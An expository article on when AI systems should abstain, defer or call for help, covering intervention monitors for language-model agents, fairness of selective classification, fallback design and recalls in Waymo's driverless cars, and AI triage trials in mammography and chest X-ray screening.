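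Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". When half the pictures were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly. Accuracy was lower on whichever type was in the majority, possibly because people expect a mix and start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so trained radiologists might react differently.

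### Gathering more information first

A system that abstains can refer the decision to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists using a stronger model and collecting more data as alternatives. Whether new information is worth collecting depends on how likely it is to change the decision.

Suppose an exam has a 0.4% risk of disease. Clearing it costs 2 units on average, and a doctor who misses nothing costs 1, so the software should send it on. But a second image costs only 0.2 units. In 80% of such cases it would lower the risk to 0.1%, and in the other 20% it would raise it to 1.6%. (These average out to 0.4%, as they must.) The software could then clear the low-risk exams at an average cost of 0.5 units and send the others to the doctor at a cost of 1:

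0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

Taking the second image before deciding saves 0.2 units per exam after subtracting the image's cost. Before that subtraction, the image is worth 0.4 units, which is the most the clinic should spend on it. If the risk were 0.01% and no second image could raise it above 0.2%, the software would clear the exam either way, so the image would be worth nothing.

The same calculation applies when a robot decides whether to ask a question. KnowNo asks a person whenever its prediction set contains more than one action, even if every action would be harmless and the question would annoy the person.

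### When uncertainty is a poor reason to step in

Many systems for supervising language-model agents step in when the estimated chance of failure is high. But if a task is already beyond rescue, help is wasted, and an agent that is doing well may be thrown off course. The relevant quantity is the value of the intervention:

value = expected result with the intervention − expected result without it

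A failure estimate predicts how carrying on will turn out, but not how the alternatives would. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured both in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They recreated the same moment in an agent's run several times and tried carrying on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the score did not distinguish between the two groups.

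Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 46.3 points to 0.6 but did not improve the decisions, because the ranking of cases by confidence stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same kind of predictor on the results of handing cases over, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09 on their utility scale.

Those tests used a perfect expert, but in a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller that had learned from the results of interventions called it in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%, while one triggered by predicted failure called it in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was to have the same model check its answer.

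Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple test of whether to intervene at all. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, an agent failed 89% of tasks, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. The threshold was 82%, so stepping in helped, by about 5 points. (Successes were so rare in the 50-task pilot that the 56% is a rough figure.) On easier question-answering tasks, a monitor with an overall AUROC of 0.94 cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% by undoing its actions when it predicted failure.

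*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. They recorded 1,864 trajectories from two agents that used simulated apps, did household tasks and shopped online. They then went back to every step except the last and tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. Each time they let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

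On the app tasks, 14 uncertainty measures together identified failing trajectories with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for one agent and 0.71 for the other. They were much worse at identifying when to help. Within a failed trajectory, the best measure for this was P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer, but its ranking of steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of giving advice at each step. P(True) was also among the worst measures at identifying failures. Helping at a random step of a successful trajectory lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

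Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured benefits. It steps in where it predicts the largest benefit, with a threshold meant to keep it from disturbing more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. It improved on leaving the agent alone in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1 point to 26, and the average depends heavily on the household tasks. When reviewing finished runs on the app tasks, a monitor that learned only which runs had failed gained 0.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the monitor trained on measured benefits. Collecting the training data requires many extra runs, since the agent has to finish the task again from every step, and the method needs access to token probabilities.

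Failure predictors for coding agents may not be measuring what is going wrong in the current run. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three causes of failure, each with its own remedy. A hard problem calls for stopping or asking a person, a weak model for switching to a better one, and a bad run for trying again. Their predictors used the agent's work so far and reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same problem reached 0.92. After they accounted for problem difficulty and model ability, the agent's work did not measurably improve the predictions.

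Retrying could still help, because in a pilot with older models the same model often solved a problem on one attempt and failed it on another. The alarms didn't show which failures a retry could fix, but better predictors might. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 on customer-service tasks, but raises the question of how much of such a result would remain when comparing runs of the same task.

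### Unequal effects across groups

Abstaining on uncertain cases raises average accuracy, but it can leave some groups worse off. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstaining widened the accuracy gaps between groups on all five data sets tested. In a task that involved judging how two sentences relate, the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On a set of portraits, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

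This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. Chest tubes are a common treatment for fluid around the lungs, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Suppose it is right about 60 of 100 such patients and wrong about 40, and is confident in 20 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If it answers only when confident, it gets 20 out of 50 right, so its accuracy for this group drops from 60% to 40%.

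When Jones and colleagues first trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group, abstention improved accuracy for all groups. Their method needs group labels during training, which developers may not have or may not be allowed to collect.

Another remedy is to change the abstention rule. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) warns that a single threshold for everyone can produce large differences in risk between groups. Its method uses abstention to meet fairness requirements, but answers fewer cases as a result. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) also rejects predictions that look discriminatory, which narrowed the differences in error rates between groups on data about reoffending. However, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that such methods usually check only a few broad groups and can miss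 problems in smaller ones.

Without such measures, abstention doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. In the *FairlyUncertain* tests, abstaining lowered the overall error rate, but methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness metrics.

Abstention rates can differ between groups for reasons other than unfairness. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on 19–22% of cases in every gender group. The rate rose with age, from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

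People whose cases the system passes to a human may also face delays and less consistent decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses lending software that withholds its uncertain predictions. Applicants from groups with little credit history in the training data then more often wait for a loan officer, who has to decide without the software's help. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, which they consider easier to defend in law, though still risky. They don't know whether the flags would improve decisions, because people often rely on a model's recommendation even when it is wrong.

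## Monitors and fallback in driverless vehicles

When software's reading of a mammogram is uncertain, the scan can wait until a doctor is free, but a driverless car moving at 72 km/h covers 20 metres for every second it waits for help. The car therefore needs runtime monitors, which check the driving system while it is in use, and a fallback, which is the behaviour the car switches to when it can no longer rely on that system.

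### From a failed check to a response

Designs differ between companies, but the sequence is usually something like this:

1. Several monitors run alongside the driving software. One checks that every sensor is sending data, and another compares the weather and position with the operational design domain. Others look for unfamiliar inputs, using scope detectors, or test whether the planned path stays clear of obstacles.
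2. When a check fails, a time limit starts. Car engineers call the time between a fault and possible harm the fault-tolerant time interval, and detection, decision and response all have to fit inside it.
3. An arbiter chooses the response. Several checks can fail together and call for different things. Heavy rain is a reason to slow down, for example, while a fire engine behind the car is a reason to clear the lane quickly. The arbiter therefore needs an order of priority.
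4. The car carries out the response. If that doesn't resolve the problem in time, the arbiter chooses a stronger one.
5. The arbiter decides when normal driving can resume.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a truck is stopped 80 metres ahead. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres, which leaves 40 metres, or two seconds, to detect the truck and decide to brake. The table gives rough times for the usual responses at that speed.

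| Response | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to half speed | About 5 seconds of gentle braking | The hazard may require a full stop |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A fraction of a second | It may depend on the same faulty sensor data |
| Ask a remote helper | Seconds to minutes | It needs a radio link and a free helper |
| Pull over and stop | Ten seconds to several minutes | There may be no safe place nearby |
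| Stop in the lane | About 4 seconds of firm braking | Other vehicles may hit the car or get stuck behind it |

Slowing down early has little downside and helps a lot, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, here from 40 metres to 10. It also gives the slower responses time to work. A remote helper who takes 20 seconds to answer cannot help a car that has two seconds left, so the car always needs a safe way to wait for the answer.

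A car can also detect a hazard and respond too weakly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had to recall cars for this in May 2026. On faster roads, they could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator to which manufacturers report defects.)

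### The simplex pattern

Engineers can verify a small program that only brakes and keeps the vehicle in its lane, even though they cannot verify every decision of a large neural network. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the simplex pattern, which combines the two. The complex controller normally drives, but a decision module switches to the simple one before the vehicle reaches a state that the simple one could not handle safely. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

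The difficult part is choosing when to switch. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the complex controller may keep control only while

d > v(t + Δ) + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, Δ is the time until the next check, and a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, a check every 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the right side is 12 + 40 = 52 metres. If the car gets closer than that, the simple controller has to take over at once.

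On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit rises to about 79 metres. A decision module that assumes a dry road would then switch 27 metres too late, even though both the formula and the simple controller are correct.

The proof also assumes that the car has detected the obstacle, and that the danger is an obstacle. A freeway lane closed off by cones can be empty for hundreds of metres before the first worker or machine. A check on the distance to the next obstacle would pass there, so the complex controller would keep driving. To catch the mistake, the car needs a separate check on whether the lane is open, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same cameras and network.

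### Alarms that come too often, too late or end too soon

To reduce false alarms, engineers can set the arbiter to react only after three flagged images in a row. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the images from a camera taking 20 a second, and the errors are independent, this would cut false reactions from one a second to about one every seven minutes. The real improvement is smaller because low sun or dirt on the lens can spoil many images in succession.

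Waiting for three alarms in a row also delays the response to real hazards. If the detector recognises a hazard in half the images, this takes 14 images on average, or 0.7 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a freeway covers 21 metres in that time. Engineers who set the rule have to weigh the risk of a frontal collision from a late alarm against the risk of a rear-end collision from needless hard braking.

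Another problem is flickering between modes. If the car enters fallback whenever a risk score passes 0.80, and the score wavers between 0.79 and 0.81, the car will repeatedly brake and speed up. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. The car might enter fallback at 0.80 but leave it only after the score has stayed below 0.60 for three seconds. As a result, the car sometimes drives slowly for longer than it needs to.

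Leaving fallback, or just setting off again after a stop, can be as dangerous as failing to stop. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall's software update had failed, and most of the known violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

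One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerns a similar situation. A car was following a traffic officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would normally assume that the officer's order still applied if a van passed between them, but a driverless car needs an explicit rule for how long a command lasts after the person who gave it disappears from view.

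### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the end point of a fallback the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. At level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

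Stopping is safer in some places than in others. A car on a quiet verge is in little danger, but one that stops in a fast lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than if it had kept moving. A stopped car can also block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum level of safety that a stop must reach to count as a minimal risk condition. He says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

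UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers the narrower case of cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane while a driver stays available. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car drives on for at least ten seconds, then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop.

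A robotaxi has no driver who can take over. At the start of 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules planned to vote in June on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those with no driver. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management and report on how their cars perform in service. UN regulations take about half a year to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not apply before about January 2027. The United States is not part of the agreement under which countries apply these regulations, so Waymo's American cars operate under state permits and federal recall law.

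### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and the city asked people to stay at home. Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked others.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may also ask a remote helper to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

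That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, but a surge in their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes: the blackout might have cut the wireless links, the cars might have rejected the helpers' suggestions, or the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog but didn't give the number of requests or the order in which helpers answered them. The order matters when robotaxis block one another, because a car whose request has been answered still can't move until a helper answers the car in front.

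Waymo responded by giving all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also said it was refining the confirmation requests to suit its larger fleet, and would revise its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police. Waymo did not say how far requests would fall, but the changes are presumably meant to make cars send fewer of them during a power cut.

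This seems a reasonable remedy for dark signals, since the cars had a suitable rule and had used it thousands of times. But 7,000 successful crossings don't show how safe the cars would have been without confirmation, because helpers may have corrected some of the cars' choices. To find out, Waymo would need to compare the cars' proposals with the helpers' answers.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

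A backlog can form quickly when requests surge. Suppose a fleet normally makes 2,000 requests an hour and each takes one minute to answer. Answering them keeps about 33 people busy for the whole hour. If a blackout multiplies the requests by ten, the work would occupy about 333 people.

Even on a normal day, 33 people would not be enough, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, standard queueing theory gives these waiting times:

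| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 25 seconds |
| 40 | 19% | Under 2 seconds |

A company with 40 helpers would therefore appear very responsive. In the blackout, its helpers could answer 40 requests a minute while 333 came in. A waiting car usually can't move on and make another request, so the queue can't grow beyond the size of the fleet. But in a fleet of 1,000 cars, most could be waiting within minutes, and the helpers would need 25 minutes to answer every car once.

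Hiring 333 people for a rare event would be expensive, and most would be idle on other days. The alternative is to reduce the work, for example by letting a helper who confirms that the power is out in a district answer for every car there at once. Helpers could also deal first with cars that block an ambulance or another robotaxi. Cars could wait where they pose no hazard, so that a long wait for help would be inconvenient instead of dangerous.

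A car could also ask for help less readily when helpers are busy, but only to a limited extent, because a wrong decision at a busy crossing does just as much harm when the queue for help is long.

California has since set time limits for some of this work. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also tell a company to make its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These limits don't cover requests from the cars, so a company could meet them with a separate telephone line for officials while its cars still waited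 in a queue.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version Waymo submitted on July 2, covers the events up to June. For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe a later filing.

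| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six cases, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June |
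| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | California restricted freeway driving on November 11, and Waymo filed another recall on November 19 |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed the defect to the driving system failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the runtime architecture, the first is a missed detection and the second is an arbitration error. The report doesn't give the frequency of each. It also contains no confidence scores, so readers can't tell whether the system assigned high confidence to the lanes being open.

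Waymo addressed both causes. It designed new software to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and let remote helpers do more once a car had entered a zone. Waymo began updating the cars on June 16, started returning them to freeways on June 25, and finished the updates by June 29.

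The autumn incidents show that the June remedy was not sufficient. The November 6 update was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered one on November 9. The closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no injuries or collisions, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. However, a fleet with a good average record can still fail repeatedly in one kind of place, just as a well-calibrated model can be badly wrong about exams from one rare scanner.

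California's order took effect on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency cited three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police hold back traffic by driving slowly in front of it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to November 5, while the federal filing dates an entry by three cars to November 9. If these are the same event, the conflicting dates leave it unclear whether it happened before or after the software update.

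The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One recall concerned officers directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished the software update for it on November 6. The other concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

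Waymo's cars were still off the freeways on November 30, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Before the cars can return to freeways in California, Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for its decision. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

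### Asking too often and driving on

During the San Francisco blackout, cars detected an unusual situation and requested help, but sent more requests than the helpers could handle. On the freeways, cars kept driving where the road was closed. More helpers would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they can't keep a car out of a closed lane unless the car or someone else alerts them before it enters.

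Changing a single threshold for caution would therefore not solve both problems. If Waymo's cars requested help less readily, they would clear dark intersections faster but might also drive past more closure signs without checking, while more requests would lengthen the queue in the next blackout. The threshold has to depend on the situation, because a car can cross a dark intersection slowly after giving way, but one that enters a construction zone at freeway speed may have only seconds before it reaches a worker.

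Both problems also involve many cars running the same software. In a blackout, they all send requests at the same time, and if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. The three cars at Burlingame entered the same closure. After the first wrong entry, a company could protect the cars behind by closing that stretch of road to the whole fleet until a person has checked it.

Waymo's remedies already rely partly on information from outside the car, such as reports of power cuts and schedules of planned roadworks. This helps when the information is accurate and arrives in time. But when a crew closes a lane at short notice after a crash, the car still has to recognise the cones itself.

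## Medical screening without a human reader

A screening clinic has an easier fallback than a driverless car, because a doctor can read any exam that the software doesn't clear. The main question is how many cancers the software misses in the exams it clears.

### The AITIC trial

The most direct evidence comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, published as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. The trial applied two reading strategies to the same 31,301 exams between March 2022 and January 2024. Of the women, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast.

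In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without software. In the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. It reported exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 (63.6% fewer) |
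| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Callback rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%) but failed its noninferiority test on callbacks. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a relative increase in callbacks of at most 5%, and the whole confidence interval had to be below that limit. The increase was 14.8%, and the whole interval, 9.0% to 20.6%, was above the limit. These increases amount to about 220 more callbacks and 30 more cancers found. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a news report by Allegretto, wrongly says that the strategy passed the callback test.

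Clearing exams can't have caused this increase, because a cleared exam never leads to a callback. The extra callbacks came from exams that radiologists read with the software's help. They were concentrated in ordinary mammography, where the callback rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and the detection rate by 1.6 per 1,000. In tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same.

### Cancers among the cleared exams

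Radiologists also read the 19,917 cleared exams under the standard strategy and found 11 cancers, or about 1 in 1,800 exams. With so few cancers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000 or as low as 1 in 3,600.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams. The workload figures imply that the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, or roughly one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. The same cut-off may therefore carry quite different risks for the two kinds of image, though the mammogram rate is based on only two cancers. Part of the gap may also arise because tomosynthesis lets radiologists see cancers that a flat image would hide, so the tomosynthesis count is more complete.

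The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 54 found only by the AI strategy and 24 found only by standard reading. Of those 24, the software had cleared 11, and radiologists had missed the other 13 while using it. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the company that makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. A fair comparison would count all 24 cancers missed by the AI strategy against the 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company also points out that only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 cases, so these cancers were probably hard to see.

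The AI strategy found more cancers because the software helped radiologists with the exams they read, not because it cleared the others. If two radiologists had also read the cleared exams, they might have found up to 11 more cancers, with about 3,600 readings for each, compared with 100 readings per cancer found under the AI strategy. A clinic could reasonably decide that its radiologists have better uses for their time, but that depends on how it weighs missed cancers against extra readings when it sets its threshold.

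The paired design can't reveal cancers that both strategies missed. Some of these will later appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Longer follow-up wouldn't show how many interval cancers each strategy would miss by itself, because a woman whose cancer either strategy found would already have had treatment. It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. The AI strategy detected 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have caused harm.

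### Two trials in which people read everything

The larger MASAI and PRAIM studies are also evidence for using AI in screening, but they gave the software less authority.

| Study | What the software decided | Radiologists per exam |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC, Spain | Whether to report an exam as normal without a reader | 0 or 2 |
| MASAI, Sweden | Whether one or two radiologists read an exam | 1 or 2 |
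| PRAIM, Germany | Which exams to tag as "normal" and when to show a warning | 2 |

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. It used the same version of Transpara as AITIC. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported screening required 44.2% fewer readings than double reading and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0.

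Because each woman had only one kind of screening, MASAI could also compare interval cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which was within the trial's limit of a 20% increase. This is the best evidence so far that AI support doesn't just find harmless cancers early. But a radiologist read every low-scoring exam, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody read them.

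*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, comes closer to answering that. It reports that radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 exams with scores of 1 to 7, or about 1 in 5,000. That is close to the AITIC rate for ordinary mammography, the only kind of image that MASAI used. However, only one radiologist read each of these exams, so a second might have found more.

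*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 57% of exams as "normal". If a radiologist dismissed an exam that the software rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and callbacks did not increase. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

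PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each exam, and some used it mainly for exams tagged "normal", so Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. They also simulated leaving the exams tagged "normal" unread. In that simulation, the gain in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and callbacks were 15.0% lower than without AI.

The simulation can count only the cancers that radiologists found in tagged exams, and the tag may have made them less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor a warning. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged exams (1 in 7,700) when at least one of them used the software, and 25 among 107,164 tagged exams (1 in 4,300) when neither did. The counts are small and the groups may have differed in other ways, but the true cancer rate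 in the first group could be higher than 1 in 7,700.

Simulations may also underestimate callbacks. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies and found that using AI for triage reduced callbacks by 11%, whereas AITIC found an increase. All of the pooled triage studies except MASAI were simulations on old exams. These simulations remove the callbacks from exams the AI clears but usually keep the radiologists' original decisions on the rest. In AITIC, radiologists read the remaining exams with the software's help and called back more women.

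### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. On average, the software detected 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. The three largest studies show why that figure doesn't settle whether clearing is safe:

| Study | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal among cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
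|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, preventive exams | 575,549 | 54.8% | 1 in 1,090 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% |

The error rates among cleared X-rays are nearly the same, but the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. Its error rate was still low because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. A clinic therefore needs to know both the error rate among cleared X-rays and the share of abnormal X-rays missed before it lets software clear exams.

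Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, since only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective, and only the Russian one, which Vasilev also led, took place under real-world conditions. That study's figures are hard to accept as they stand, because they imply that 45% of people at preventive exams had an abnormal X-ray and that the software raised no false alarms. The review puts the usual share of abnormal X-rays at 1% to 20%. Perhaps the study counted any flagged X-ray as abnormal.

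### What the score means

Transpara's score ranks exams by suspicion. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the program rates suspicious regions on a scale up to 98, takes the highest rating in the exam, and converts that rating to a score from 1 to 10. The makers set the 10-point scale so that about a tenth of exams receive each score. A score of 7 is therefore neither a probability of cancer nor an estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong.

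Clearing exams that score 1 to 7 should remove about 70% of all exams, but the share was 64% in AITIC and 76% in the early MASAI analysis. The cut-off doesn't determine the workload or the number of missed cancers, so each clinic has to measure both. Vara's software similarly scores exams from 0 to 1, and its developers set the cut-offs using older German exams.

Researchers are working on separate uncertainty estimates for mammography. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a framework, presented at a radiology conference, that gives radiologists an estimate of how reliable the software's reading is. It had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, so about 1 in 19 negative results was wrong. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, calling every exam negative would give a negative predictive value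 above 99%. The test cases must therefore have included far more cancers than usual, and the result provides little evidence about clearing exams automatically.

### Checks on scanners and image quality

A risk score does not measure whether the software is suited to the image it is scoring. MASAI largely avoided this problem by using a single model of scanner. The Swiss results on Philips images suggest that technical differences can matter a great deal for some products, although Lång and colleagues expected them to matter less than differences between radiologists. PRAIM included scanners from five manufacturers, so it provides better evidence that its software works on varied equipment.

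The simplest safeguard is to send an exam to radiologists when the software can't produce a score. MASAI did this, and 306 of the 39,996 exams in its early analysis had no score. In an Australian study, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, 296 of 7,829 exams had no score for technical reasons. Five of those exams came from women with cancer, and two of the five cancers appeared only after screening. This safeguard doesn't catch exams that the software scores but misreads.

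IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor. It includes an explicit quality check. In its main trial, the system could grade images from 96.1% of 900 patients, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients.

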